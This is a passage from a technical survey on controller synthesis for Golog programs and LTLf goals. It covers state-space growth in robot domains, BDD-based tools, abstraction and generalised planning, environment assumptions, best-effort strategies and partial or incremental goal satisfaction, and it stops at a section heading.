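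This is true, but the main reason for the growth does not depend on the program. A new dish has its own condition, which combines with every condition of every other dish, whereas a new room only gives each dish one more place to be. Some of the growth from rooms in the published figures is also avoidable. Without the record of visited rooms and the worlds where a dish is in two places, adding a second room would give 49 nodes instead of 109, while adding a second dish would still give 150.

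Choosing dishes one at a time also means choosing an order. Ten dirty dishes in a room can be loaded onto the robot in 10! orders, or about 3.6 million. Different orders lead to the same state once the same dishes are loaded, so the arena needs a state for each set of dishes that might be loaded, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these. If the dishes are interchangeable, only the number loaded matters, which leaves 11 cases. The method cannot use this because each dish has its own name and its own actions.

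Hofmann and Claßen see the same problem in the warehouse, which they compare to Gripper, a classic planning problem in which a robot moves balls from one room to another. The order doesn't affect the result, but the system considers every order. Boxes make this worse than balls because handling each one takes several steps. The robot may add bubble wrap, takes the box, may drop it, carries it to a shelf and puts it down. With two boxes, every way of handling the first can combine with every way of handling the second.

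Most of this work is unnecessary for the goal. The specification for the warehouse, as printed, is

> F ∀o. In(o, b₁) ⊃ ¬Broken(o) ∧ At(o, s₂)

which requires the contents of b₁ to be unbroken and on shelf s₂. It does not mention b₂. The robot can wrap b₁, move it and stop, whatever is in the other box. The arena still contains everything the robot might do with b₂, and this box alone accounts for the increase from 162 nodes to 7,584. Hofmann and Claßen suggest detecting such symmetries as future work, but symmetry would not help with a box that is simply irrelevant.

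### How the program grows

The dishwasher program has seven lines, however many objects there are. The method works on the program with every pick written out as separate branches, though, and this version contains

- D actions for unloading,
- R + 1 for driving,
- R × D for loading, and
- R × D for people leaving dishes.

For one room and one dish that makes 5 different actions, for two of each 13, and for ten of each 221.

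The program graph has R + 2 nodes for R rooms, because each room needs its own node. Adding dishes adds edges but no nodes. Those edges include R × D at every node, for people leaving any of the D dishes in any of the R rooms. The graph has 3 nodes and 9 edges with one room and one dish, and 12 nodes and 1,350 edges with ten of each.

In the warehouse, more boxes also mean more nodes. The program that remains after the robot picks b₁ ("put b₁ down") differs from the one that remains after it picks b₂ ("put b₂ down"), so each box needs its own copy of the steps that handle it. The number of nodes grows only in proportion to the number of boxes, so this explains little of the arena's growth. Its main effect is to add work at each node, because every edge has a guard that the implementation must evaluate.

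### Why small graphs take hours

Building a graph of only 483 nodes took 31 minutes because the implementation calls the theorem prover at each node, both to evaluate the conditions there and to check the types it splits. In the worst case, Zarrieß's consistency check for a single type uses a set of axioms exponentially larger than the input and takes time exponential in the size of that set.

The average time per node in the tables rises with the size of the program. The four dishwasher runs that finished have 5, 8, 8 and 11 different actions, and they took 0.12, 0.63, 1.04 and 3.90 seconds per node. Adding objects therefore increases both the number of nodes and the time each node takes, and these two increases multiply.

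Hofmann and Claßen say their method has more trouble with the warehouse partly because of the formulas. The warehouse's actions affect objects that are not among their arguments, so regression adds quantifiers and makes the formulas more complex. This is plausible, but the average times per node do not show it. The two-box warehouse took 1.76 seconds per node, less than half as long as the three-room dishwasher. The warehouse is harder in these runs mainly because of the number of nodes.

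The reported times also include the search for a strategy, which Hofmann and Claßen do not time separately. One backward computation should be quick, but their algorithm may have to repeat it for many guesses about where the robot can safely stop. In the reconstructed arena for one room and two dishes, 36 states are final and accepting, so there are about 69 billion (2³⁶) possible guesses. The whole run took 155 seconds, so the algorithm must have found a good guess after trying only a tiny fraction of them.

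The clearest case is one room with three dishes, which produced no result in two hours. By the formula above, its arena has 988 nodes, about an eighth as many as the warehouse arena that the same program completed. At 3.9 seconds per node, as with three rooms, construction would have finished in a little over an hour. Each node must have taken more than 7 seconds on average, unless the search for a strategy used up the rest of the time.

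Reasoning with a theorem prover adds little in the dishwasher example. All the rooms and dishes have names, so once the starting arrangement is known, a program could use a table to look up whether each fact is true or false. The warehouse example needs the theorem prover because nobody has listed what is in the boxes.

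## How far do better encodings and more detailed programs push the limit?

For their 2026 work on propositional theories, De Giacomo and colleagues built SYFT4GOLOG, a synthesis tool that needs no theorem prover. It solves the game by working backward in the usual way, but avoids most of the computation by never listing the states one by one.

### Storing a set of states as a diagram

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a set of states as a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose there are two dishes, d₁ and d₂, and each may or may not be clean and may or may not be on the robot. In 9 of the 16 combinations, every dish is clean or on the robot. This diagram picks out those nine:

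| | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is d₁ clean? | go to 3 | go to 2 |
| 2 | Is d₁ on the robot? | go to 3 | not in the set |
| 3 | Is d₂ clean? | in the set | go to 4 |
| 4 | Is d₂ on the robot? | in the set | not in the set |

A full tree for four facts would have 15 questions. The diagram has only four because it skips questions whose answers make no difference, and all routes that settle d₁ share the same questions about d₂.

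Ten dishes need 20 questions in this pattern to represent a set of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. The number of questions depends heavily on their order. If all the questions about whether a dish is clean come before those about whether it is on the robot, the diagram has to keep track of which dishes were not clean. It then needs 2 × (2^D − 1) questions for D dishes, which is 2,046 for ten dishes. For thirty dishes it needs more than two billion, compared with 60 in the better order.

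Logical operations such as "and", "or" and "for every reaction" work directly on the diagrams, so one round of the backward computation handles all states at once. The time and memory this takes depend on the size of the diagrams. An irregular set of states can have a much larger diagram than a regular set with far more states.

In a multi-terminal BDD, the questions can lead to any of several labels rather than just "yes" or "no". Such a diagram can give the next state of an automaton for every combination of facts. *Engineering an LTLf synthesis tool* (Duret-Lutz and colleagues, 2025) stores a whole automaton as an array of these diagrams with shared parts. SYFT4GOLOG stores the program graph in a similar way and then converts it to ordinary BDDs. For the domain, it uses the method from *PDDL to DFA* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and Parretti, 2025), which translates descriptions in PDDL, the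 standard planning language, into symbolic automata.

### Three domains and three levels of detail

De Giacomo and colleagues tested the tool on adapted versions of the dishwasher and warehouse robots and on Blocksworld, a classic planning problem. In their Blocksworld, the robot must take apart a tower of n blocks and put every block on the table. Picking up a block may fail, but only once per block. In the warehouse, every shelf holds one box, and the robot must bring all the boxes to its starting shelf.

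For each domain they wrote three programs, which leave less and less open:

```
Free choice:   (any action)* ; goal?
Any order:     (subtask₁ | subtask₂ | … | subtaskₙ)* ; goal?
Fixed order:   subtask₁ ; subtask₂ ; … ; subtaskₙ ; goal?
```

Each subtask involves one object, such as a box to be delivered. The reported times are averages of three runs, each limited to 600 seconds on a laptop with an Intel Core i7-12700H processor and 16 GB of memory.

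As a baseline, they translated the same programs into LDLf, linear dynamic logic on finite traces. LDLf extends LTLf with regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition, much like Golog programs. Both versions use the same software to represent the domain and solve the game. These are the largest instances that SYFT4GOLOG solved:

| Domain | Free choice | Any order | Fixed order |
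|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | about 8 blocks | about 8 blocks | 11 blocks |
| Warehouse | 7 shelves | 21 shelves | 29 shelves, still within the limit |
| Dishwasher, nine rooms | 6–7 dishes | 6–7 dishes | more than 30 dishes |

With free choice, the LDLf versions did about as well as the Golog programs. With more structure, the Golog programs did better in the warehouse and dishwasher domains. In the warehouse, the Golog program that allows subtasks in any order even outperformed the LDLf version with a fixed order. Allowing any order tripled the number of shelves that could be handled but did not help in the dishwasher domain. De Giacomo and colleagues do not explain this difference.

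### Why the 2025 and 2026 results are hard to compare

De Giacomo and colleagues also wanted to know whether their tool could handle larger instances than Hofmann and Claßen had reported. It handled thirty dishes, compared with two in the earlier work, but neither group ran both tools on the same problem, and the newer problems are much easier for their size.

One reason is that SYFT4GOLOG always starts from a single known arrangement. Hofmann and Claßen's method has to find a strategy for every starting arrangement their theory allows, and with three rooms and one dish there are nine.

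Each dish also has fewer possible conditions in the 2026 version. With nine rooms, a dish in the 2025 version can be in any of 12 conditions. In the 2026 version, each dish starts in a known room and the robot can unload it only in the kitchen, which leaves at most four conditions: in its room, dirty on the robot, clean on the robot, or delivered. If the kitchen counts as a tenth place for the robot, seven dishes give 10 × 4⁷ = 163,840 arrangements, compared with 10 × 12⁷, or about 358 million, in the 2025 version.

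The goals also differ, since Hofmann and Claßen's method tracks a temporal formula during the run, while the 2026 programs test a goal condition once at the end. The newer experiments also ran on a machine with twice the memory and a processor five years newer, though with a time limit of ten minutes instead of two or four hours. The published figures therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from the diagrams.

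### Linear in the program, exponential in the domain

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the time for synthesis grows only linearly with the length of the program. The program graph has a number of nodes N proportional to the program's length, and F facts have at most 2^F combinations of truth values. The arena therefore has at most

> N × 2^F

states, and solving the game takes time linear in the arena's size. Doubling the length of the program doubles this bound, but so does adding a single fact to the domain.

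In the warehouse example, the number of facts affects the bound far more than the size of the program graph does. Going from six boxes and seven shelves to seven boxes and eight shelves raises the number of facts of the form "box b is at shelf s" from 42 to 56, and the extra 14 facts multiply the bound by 16,384. The program graph for the fixed order grows from 32 nodes to about 37.

For LDLf, the factor N becomes the size of an automaton, which in the worst case is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Yet De Giacomo and colleagues also prove that Golog and LDLf can express exactly the same properties of finite runs, namely those that a finite automaton can recognise. LTLf cannot express all of these properties. For example, the program (a; a)* permits only runs with an even number of steps, which no LTLf formula can require. The proof relies on programs with procedures that may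 call one another as their last step, because programs without procedures can express only some of these properties.

The two languages can have the same expressive power but need such different amounts of computation because the theorem applies only to programs in which the run so far determines what remains to be executed. Such a program is already deterministic, so the tool doesn't have to determinise it. For some properties, such as the requirement that the final code at the warehouse door match an earlier one, the programmer therefore has to write an enormous program. Like the automaton, a Golog program would have to distinguish every possible set of earlier codes, so for five digits it would need more than four billion nodes. The modeller could instead add 32 facts to the domain to record which codes have appeared, but those facts have the same four billion combinations.

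The benchmark programs are nowhere near this worst case. For two to six boxes, De Giacomo and colleagues list the sizes of the program graphs and of the corresponding LDLf automata. They follow simple formulas, where n is the number of boxes:

| Program for the warehouse | Golog graph | LDLf automaton |
|---|---|---|
| free choice | 3 | 4 |
| any order | 4n + 3 | 5n + 3 |
| fixed order | 5n + 2 | 5n + 3 |

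The LDLf automata are only slightly larger, so their final size cannot explain much of the gap in running time. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that the Golog graphs include the preconditions of actions on their edges, so the tool can discard impossible moves early. The time spent constructing the automaton may also contribute, but they report only total times.

### What a fixed order gains and loses

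The graph for free choice is the smallest but usually gives the slowest synthesis. A more detailed program has more nodes but lets the robot reach far fewer combinations of facts. If the robot can deliver 30 dishes in any order, the dishes already delivered can form any of 2³⁰ sets, more than a billion. A fixed order allows only 31, because the position in the program determines which dishes are done.

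This works only if the programmer chooses a suitable order. In Blocksworld, the robot has to unstack the tower from the top down. With 11 blocks, it has to move ten, and only one of the roughly 3.6 million possible orders works. The result for 11 blocks therefore shows how the tool performs once someone has found that order.

Sometimes no fixed order of tasks works. Suppose the coffee robot has to serve two offices, A and B, and each door can open only once. Pressing the button closes any open door, and the environment chooses which of the remaining doors opens. The robot can succeed only by serving whichever office opens first, pressing again and serving the other. A program that requires A before B excludes this strategy. If B opens first, the program forbids the robot to go there yet, and pressing again closes B for good. The reverse order fails when A opens first.

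A synthesis tool would correctly report that neither program has a winning strategy, but a program that allows either order would have one. After such a failure, the programmer can try again with fewer restrictions, but in the dishwasher domain that lowers the limit from more than 30 dishes to six or seven. Fixing only choices that cannot affect the outcome, such as which of two dirty dishes in the same room the robot loads first, is safer.

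### Building only the states that matter

A strategy needs only one good action at each point, but it has to work against every reaction to that action. Suppose the robot has four actions at each turn, each with two possible reactions, and the game lasts five turns. There are (4 × 2)⁵ = 32,768 ways to play, but a strategy has to cover only 2⁵ = 32 of them. Proving that no strategy exists requires only one bad reaction to each action, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 plays. In a real arena, many plays pass through the same states, so the savings are smaller.

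On-the-fly synthesis takes advantage of this by solving the game while building it, and it stops once the winner from the initial state is determined. Hofmann and Claßen also build their arena step by step, but they finish it before they look for a strategy. Duret-Lutz and colleagues solve the game directly on their multi-terminal diagrams during construction, and their tool, ltlfsynt, outperformed existing ones on their benchmarks. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* reports that ltlfsynt was the top-ranked LTLf synthesiser in the 2025 reactive synthesis competition. An on-the-fly solver may still have to build the whole game if it chooses poorly which parts to explore first.

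SYFT4GOLOG builds its whole symbolic arena first, which seems wasteful in Blocksworld. With eight blocks, there are at most eight heights for the remaining tower, nine possibilities for what the robot is holding, and 2⁸ records of which blocks have already caused a failure. This gives at most 18,432 arrangements, which an ordinary search from the starting state could go through in well under a second. But the diagrams have to represent at least 64 facts about which block is on what, and most combinations of these facts can never arise. The limit of about eight blocks is probably due more to this encoding than to the difficulty of the game.

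### Counting dishes instead of naming them

Building fewer states helps less when most of them are reachable and relevant, as with dishes that can turn up in any room. Symmetry reduction shrinks such a game by treating states as the same if they differ only in which dish is which. With ten rooms, it is enough to know how many dishes are in each of the 13 possible conditions, instead of the condition of each dish. There are C(22, 10) = 646,646 ways to divide ten dishes among 13 conditions, where C(22, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 things from 22. The robot can be in 11 places, which gives

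> 11 × 646,646 = 7,113,106

arrangements instead of about 1.5 trillion. For R rooms and D dishes, the general formula is (R + 1) × C(D + R + 2, D). If the number of rooms stays the same, the count now grows as a power of D instead of exponentially. Twenty dishes in ten rooms give about 2.5 billion arrangements, compared with 2 × 10²³ if each dish counts separately.

A strategy for the smaller game contains instructions such as "load any dirty dish from r₃", and the robot can choose any dish that fits. This is valid only if the actions, the program and the goal treat all the dishes alike. If the goal mentions d₁, the tool has to track d₁ separately and can count only the other nine dishes, which gives 11 × 13 × C(21, 9), or about 42 million, arrangements. The number of dishes in each condition is no longer enough to describe the state if relations between dishes matter, such as which dish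 is stacked on which. The same is true of the blocks in Blocksworld.

### One solution for any number of objects

Even with counting, the game gets larger with every dish. Generalised planning looks for one solution that works for any number of objects. A simple approach records only whether each count is zero. With 13 conditions and 11 places for the robot, this gives at most 11 × 2¹³ = 90,112 combinations, however many dishes there are.

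Dong, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning*, construct such models automatically for classical planning, in which every action has a single known outcome. They group objects that the goal and current facts do not distinguish into a "bag" and use one counter for each bag. The counters must be independent. For example, if each occupied gripper holds one ball, the number of held balls always equals the number of occupied grippers, so the method counts ball-gripper pairs. Dong and colleagues prove that, for a suitable class of domains, a plan for the counters works exactly when the corresponding detailed plan works for bags of any size.

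In one of their examples, some balls in room S belong in room A and the rest belong in room B. The plan is to push a ball to A as long as S contains one that belongs there, and likewise for B. This plan is a loop, so it needs a proof that it ends. Their solver accepts certain loops if some counter goes down more often than up in each round. It may fail to recognise that a plan works, because programs that raise and lower counters can simulate any computer, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a program stops.

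In the simplest domain with grippers, the solver took about 0.02 seconds whether an instance had 7 balls and grippers or 22, because both have the same abstract model. Producing the abstract model took less than seven seconds on average in a domain with about 283 million possible actions. But the solver ran out of time or memory in most of the nine domains, even with 30 minutes and 8 GB, because the abstract problems still had too many counters and other variables, although the number of objects no longer mattered.

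In an abstract model, an adversarial environment may be able to keep these loops running forever, even if they would end in reality. Suppose the model records only whether any dishes are dirty. After the robot loads one, there may or may not be any left, so the model has to allow both outcomes, and the environment could choose "some are left" every time. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Mancanelli (2025), in *Situation Calculus Temporally Lifted Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, address this kind of problem with linear temporal logic constraints on whole runs. Here, a suitable constraint would be that if the robot keeps loading dishes and nobody leaves new ones, it eventually loads the last.

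In their framework, a single first-order theory describes all instances of a problem, and a propositional theory is the abstract model for all of them. If the constraints hold in the detailed theory and the abstract model can reproduce everything that happens there, each winning abstract strategy has a detailed version that achieves the goal. They demonstrate the method on a program that manipulates a data structure. Huang (2026) also looks for solutions that work for any number of objects, with goals in first-order temporal logic, in *Generalized Planning with Lifted Temporal Goals*, a master's thesis that Hofmann supervised.

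Abstraction can also merge actions. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) belongs to a line of work that relates an abstract action theory to a detailed one. Each abstract action stands for a Golog program, and each abstract fluent for a formula about the detailed facts. For example, "clear r₁" could stand for driving to r₁, loading everything dirty there and returning. The abstract game has no separate states for the steps within that program. If visitors can leave dishes during those steps, the abstract action needs outcomes that include those dishes. Otherwise, the strategy may rely on a room being clean when it is not.

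Someone still has to find a useful abstraction, and language models may be able to help. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) gave GPT-4o a planning domain, a problem instance and a purpose in plain English, and asked it for an abstract version. The tasks included merging alternatives (booking a hotel or an Airbnb becomes booking accommodation), merging sequences (entering a username and then a password becomes logging in) and dropping details such as a room's view. Planning software and human experts checked the answers. GPT-4o made almost no errors when it dropped details but more when it merged alternatives or sequences, and it handled actions better than the associated fluents. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these error rates are weak evidence about current models.

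Banihashemi and colleagues did not ask the language model to state how the abstract actions correspond to detailed ones, and they did not formally verify its answers. A plan for an unverified abstraction may fail in the detailed domain. But the underlying theory gives conditions for a correct abstraction, covering the initial facts and the preconditions and effects of the abstract actions, and one can try to prove these conditions from the detailed theory. If a tool proved them for every proposal it accepted, the language model's mistakes would waste time but could not make the result unsound.

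### Trying only some of the environment's moves

Trying only some of the environment's moves, for example in random simulations, also saves work and scales well, but it gives up the guarantee. Suppose the environment makes ten choices in a run, each with four options, and just one of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences defeats the strategy. A thousand random runs would miss that sequence about 99.9% of the time.

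In *Guess and then Check*, Gu, Moezkarimi and Sirjani use sampling only to find a candidate controller. They first consider all of the system's actions but only some of the environment's, which produces a controller that may be too optimistic. They then follow this controller and check every action of the environment. If a neglected action leads to a state that the controller does not cover, they guess again from that state. Checking one controller in this way is enough to prove that it reaches its goal safely, because the proof does not depend on the rest of the game.

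Checking only the finished strategy saves more work when the strategy reaches less of the game arena. In Hofmann and Claßen's warehouse with two boxes, the strategy covers 2,038 of the arena's 7,584 nodes, so the check could skip nearly three quarters of them. For the dishwasher robot with three rooms and one dish, the strategy covers 413 of 483 nodes, so the check could skip only 70.

Gu and colleagues tried their method on two robots that deliver goods on a small grid, where wet floors can make them slip. It explored far fewer states than the full model contains, but the evaluation is preliminary and used random simulation instead of the learning they plan to use. They do not prove that the method finds a controller whenever one exists, so a failed search is weaker evidence that no controller exists than a negative answer from exhaustive synthesis.

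## What can be done when no strategy wins against every environment?

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel into a room behind a locked door. It can press a button to request entry, and after each press the environment either opens the door or leaves it shut. The backward computation starts from the states where the parcel is in the room and adds the state where the door is open, because the robot can then drive in. It never adds the state where the door is shut, because a press may leave the door shut. No strategy guarantees delivery, so the specification is unrealizable.

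This is a proof about the model. It includes a rule for the environment, here "never open the door", that defeats every strategy. The robot may still succeed, because the door may open at the first press. Delivery in the real building might even be guaranteed, if someone behind the door, whom the model omits, always answers within a minute.

A solver that runs out of time has not shown that no strategy exists. Hofmann and Claßen's program produced no result for one room and three dishes, even though the strategy for two dishes also works for three. If a tool reports "no strategy found" both when it times out and when it has proved that no strategy exists, the engineer cannot tell whether to change the model or buy a faster computer.

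After a genuine proof of unrealizability, the engineer can either restrict the environment or ask less of the robot.

### Restricting the environment

A counter can limit how often the door stays shut. If the limit is three, the fourth press must open the door, so the robot can guarantee delivery after at most four presses. This guarantee depends on the door staying shut at most three times. In the coffee robot example, the fluent CanOpen limits how often each door can open, and the robot's guarantee depends on that limit. In the Blocksworld experiments, the guarantee depends on each block slipping at most once, so the robot needs at most two attempts per block.

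Each counter also enlarges the game. A counter with a limit of three has four possible values, so separate counters for ten doors can multiply the number of states by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

A counter can limit the rate of interference instead of the total. In another Blocksworld example, by De Giacomo and colleagues, the robot puts blocks on the table one by one, and the environment may stack a block again only every other time. The robot therefore gets at least one block closer to its goal every two moves, so if ten blocks are off the table, 20 moves are enough. If the environment could stack a block after every move, the robot might never finish.

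A separate environment program can also restrict the order of events. In the one De Giacomo and colleagues write for the coffee robot, the environment responds to each button press by opening some door that can still open, and to every other action with Success. A program for the parcel door might allow the door to stay shut once but require it to open at the next press. The guarantee then holds as long as the environment program permits each reaction at the point where it occurs. De Giacomo and colleagues combine the program graphs of the robot and the environment into one, so their synthesis procedure still works.

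An environment program may run out of permitted reactions. Once every door has used up its openings, the coffee robot's environment has no permitted reaction to another press. A definition that only required success after every permitted reaction would count that press as a success, because there would be no reactions to check. De Giacomo and colleagues avoid this by also requiring at least one permitted reaction.

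As a further option, they mention a temporal constraint on the environment's behaviour, written in LTL, the version of LTLf for infinite runs. For the parcel door, it could be

> G F press → G F open

One option is to assume that if the robot keeps pressing the button for ever, the door keeps opening. Such a constraint is called a fairness assumption. It allows the door to stay shut for a million presses, but not for ever. The strategy "press until the door opens, then drive in" now wins, but it guarantees only that the robot delivers eventually, not within any fixed number of presses.

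If the door stays shut a fourth time, the robot can tell that the counter's limit has failed. But it can never detect a failure of the fairness assumption because, as *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) points out, something that is supposed to happen eventually may still happen later. A robot that relies on fairness therefore needs a separate rule for when to call for help.

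### Winning by breaking the assumption

Suppose the engineer shortens the assumption to G F open, meaning that the door keeps opening, and specifies "if the assumption holds, the robot delivers the parcel". The door opens only after a press, so a robot that never presses the button makes the assumption false. It then satisfies the specification without delivering anything. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises a win if no player gets injured, and then injures one.

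One remedy is to accept only assumptions that the environment can keep whatever the robot does. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) already imposed this condition. The short assumption fails this test because the environment cannot open the door without a press, while the longer one passes because the environment can open the door after every press. A synthesis tool can run this test by swapping the roles and looking for an environment strategy that enforces the assumption.

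*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) treats an assumption as the set of environment strategies that the robot considers possible. In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin define these as the strategies that satisfy the assumption whatever the robot does, so the robot cannot make any of them break it. The robot has to succeed against all of them.

Even if the environment can satisfy its assumptions at the start, it may later make a move that lets the robot force it to violate them. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, use an established check that also covers these later states. The check replaces the robot's obligations with an impossible goal, so the robot can win only by making the environment break an assumption. If the robot can win this game from any state that the environment can reach, the original specification allows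 the robot to force a violation. Their tool can then find a minimal set of assumptions responsible, but it issues a warning rather than rejecting the specification.

Another remedy is to change what counts as a win for the system. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, the environment must keep sending requests but may not repeat a request before the system grants it, and the system must grant each request at the next step. By granting nothing, the system forces the environment either to repeat a request or to stop sending them, both of which violate the assumptions about its behaviour. Synthesis for GR(1), a restricted class of temporal specifications, rules out this strategy by requiring the system to obey its step-by-step rules for as long as the environment obeys its own. But if the system only has to grant each request eventually, the strategy works again, because there is no step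 at which the system has broken its rule.

Assumptions can also fail even when the robot did nothing to cause it. If the door stays shut a fourth time, a specification of the form "if the assumption holds, the robot delivers" no longer requires anything, and the robot may put the parcel down and leave. Bloem and colleagues describe methods that make strategies more robust. One method tolerates up to k violations, provided the environment then satisfies the assumption for long enough for the system to recover.

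### Best-effort strategies

Aminof and colleagues also consider what the robot should do when it cannot guarantee its goal even under the assumption. One strategy dominates another if it reaches the goal against every environment strategy that the other succeeds against. It strictly dominates the other if it also reaches the goal against at least one that defeats the other. A strategy is best-effort if no strategy strictly dominates it.

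For example, suppose the room has a front door and a back door, and the robot has only enough battery to try one. The table shows the robot's three options.

| Doors that would open | Go home | Try the front | Try the back |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | fails | fails | fails |
| front only | fails | delivers | fails |
| back only | fails | fails | delivers |
| both | fails | delivers | delivers |

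Going home is not a best-effort strategy, because trying either door does better in two rows and no worse in the others. The other two strategies are best-effort, since each succeeds in a row where the other fails. Neither is preferable by definition, but an assumption about the environment can favour one. If we assume the back door always opens, only the last two rows remain, and trying the back door succeeds in both.

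A strategy is dominant if it dominates all others. According to *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024), every winning strategy is dominant, and every dominant strategy is best-effort. No strategy in the table is dominant, but a best-effort strategy always exists.

To find a best-effort strategy, Aminof and colleagues divide histories into three kinds. A history is winning if the robot can still force the goal, pending if it cannot but some behaviour of the environment would still let it succeed, and losing otherwise. After every history that can arise under it, a best-effort strategy forces the goal if the history is winning and keeps success possible if the history is pending. With the original parcel door, which may stay shut for ever, the robot must therefore keep pressing until the door opens, then drive in. Giving up after ten presses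 would not be best-effort, because the eleventh might have worked.

The algorithm solves one game against a hostile environment and another with a cooperative one. It uses the first solution wherever the robot can force the goal and the second everywhere else. If there is an assumption about the environment, the algorithm also solves a third game to find the states where the environment can still satisfy that assumption. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) notes that the resulting strategy enforces the goal as soon as the environment's cooperation makes this possible.

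If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, so the robot never gives up an achievable guarantee by using a best-effort strategy. Best-effort synthesis has the same worst-case complexity as ordinary synthesis, and *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) found only a small overhead in practice. But a best-effort strategy may keep the robot at a broken door all night, because the definition ignores time and other work the robot could be doing.

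### Achieving some of the goals

If a robot has several goals, it may be able to guarantee some of them but not all. Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, illustrate this with a robot that should visit five rooms. One path leads to Room 1 for certain. The other leads to a switch, where the environment decides whether the robot can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. What the robot should do depends on what it is trying to maximise:

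- **Max-guarantee** synthesis maximises the goals that the robot can promise in advance. It chooses Room 1, because the robot cannot promise any particular room on the other path.
- **Max-observation** synthesis maximises the number of goals that the robot is sure to achieve, whichever they turn out to be. It chooses the switch, which always leads to two rooms.
- **Incremental max-observation** synthesis maximises this number again after every history. Suppose the robot has visited Room 2 and can now either continue to Room 3 or go down to Rooms 4 and 5. Going down gives three rooms in total, so the robot does that.

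Counting goals treats them all as equal, so Cao and colleagues also allow weights. If Room 1 is worth three times as much as any other room, the robot should go there. They also show how to guarantee a chosen set of goals first and then maximise the rest. This is useful for safety rules, which a robot should not break to make an extra delivery.

They tested their methods on 1,145 unrealizable specifications from the reactive synthesis competition, each with 2 to 50 requirements. Within 300 seconds, max-guarantee synthesis solved 1,060 of them, and the three versions of max-observation synthesis solved between 1,005 and 1,008. Max-observation achieved a higher value than max-guarantee in only 16 cases, so the difference in the five-room example rarely mattered in these benchmarks.

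*Multi-Property Synthesis* finds every set of goals that the robot can guarantee in advance. Trying each set separately can take a long time, since 17 goals have 131,072 subsets, so the method applies the backward computation to pairs of a state and a set of goals. A pair is in the result if the robot can achieve all the goals in the set from that state, whatever the environment does.

In the paper's example, there are three goals, and the robot has two possible moves. After the first move, the environment decides whether the robot achieves all three goals or only goals 1 and 2. The second move always achieves goals 2 and 3. The robot can therefore promise goals 1 and 2 or goals 2 and 3, but not goals 1 and 3 together. If kᵢ means "goal i is in the set", a single formula describes all the sets it can promise:

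> ¬k₁ ∨ ¬k₃

This formula covers six of the eight subsets, including the empty set. Such formulas tend to be short because a robot that can achieve a set of goals can also achieve any subset of them. The method adds one yes-or-no variable for each goal and then runs the usual symbolic computation.

The paper reports speedups of up to two orders of magnitude over trying the subsets separately. But only two of the 15 instances listed in its main text show a speedup of about 100, and trying the subsets separately took at most 0.02 seconds for each of them. The others ran 1.6 to 13 times faster. The largest navigation problem, with 17 goals and about 100 million states, took 17 minutes instead of 47.

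In the five-room example, this method would report only Room 1 at the start, because the set has to be the same whatever the environment does. Once the environment has set the switch, the same computation shows that the robot can guarantee two rooms. The paper proposes several extensions, including using this information during a run.

### Goals that arrive during a run

The robot may also receive a new goal while working on another. Suppose it must visit r₁ and then r₂, and after it visits r₁, someone asks it to visit r₃ as well. Synthesising a strategy for both goals from scratch would send it back to r₁. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* instead evaluates the original goal from the start of the run and the new one from the moment it arrives. The robot then has to visit only r₂ and r₃, and a visit to r₃ before the new goal arrived does not count.

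The algorithm keeps an automaton for each goal and updates its current state after every step. When a new goal arrives, the algorithm builds an automaton for that goal, combines it with the stored ones and solves the resulting game. Reusing the stored automata saves time because translating formulas into automata is usually the slowest step. In tests with a one-hour limit per instance, this method added 892 of 1,230 goals, while a simpler version that rewrote the old formulas and translated them again each time added 692.

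A new goal may be impossible to combine with the old ones, or it may come too late. If someone asks the coffee robot for a second cup in office A after A's door has opened for the last time, the robot cannot deliver it under any strategy. The algorithm detects such conflicts but does not determine which goal to drop. The paper suggests ranking the goals and keeping the most important ones that the robot can achieve together. If the robot rejects the new goal, it can continue with its old strategy and keep its old guarantee.

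### Worst cases and probabilities

Cao and colleagues object to the usual approach because real environments are rarely fully adversarial. Suppose each press has a 10% chance of opening the parcel door, independently of earlier presses. The chance that the door is still shut is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, after 50 presses and about 0.003% after 100. The task is still unrealizable under worst-case synthesis.

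The alternative is to model the world as a Markov decision process, which assigns a probability to each outcome of an action, and to look for the strategy most likely to succeed. If p is the probability that a robot which keeps pressing eventually delivers the parcel, then

> p = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × p

and therefore p = 1. The backward computation no longer requires success after every reaction, but takes a weighted average over the reactions. *Multi-Property Synthesis* proposes this as another extension, and related methods already calculate trade-offs between the probabilities of several goals. Probabilities would also settle the choice between the front and back doors, which best-effort synthesis leaves open.

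But someone has to supply the probabilities, and the result can depend heavily on them. If the door's motor is broken one day in a hundred, the robot fails on at least 1% of days, however often it presses. The figure of 0.003% was wrong because it treated the presses as independent. A worst-case guarantee needs no probabilities, and it also covers rare events, which matter when many robots are working. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 100 deliveries a day will encounter a one-in-a-million event about every ten days.

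*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* argues that safety-critical applications need formal guarantees. This is a good reason to require that safety properties hold against every environment, but not necessarily to require the same of every task. The parcel robot cannot guarantee delivery, but it can guarantee that it never drives into a shut door, so an engineer can require that guarantee against every environment and accept a high probability of delivery.

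## Can a strategy satisfy its specification and still do the wrong thing?

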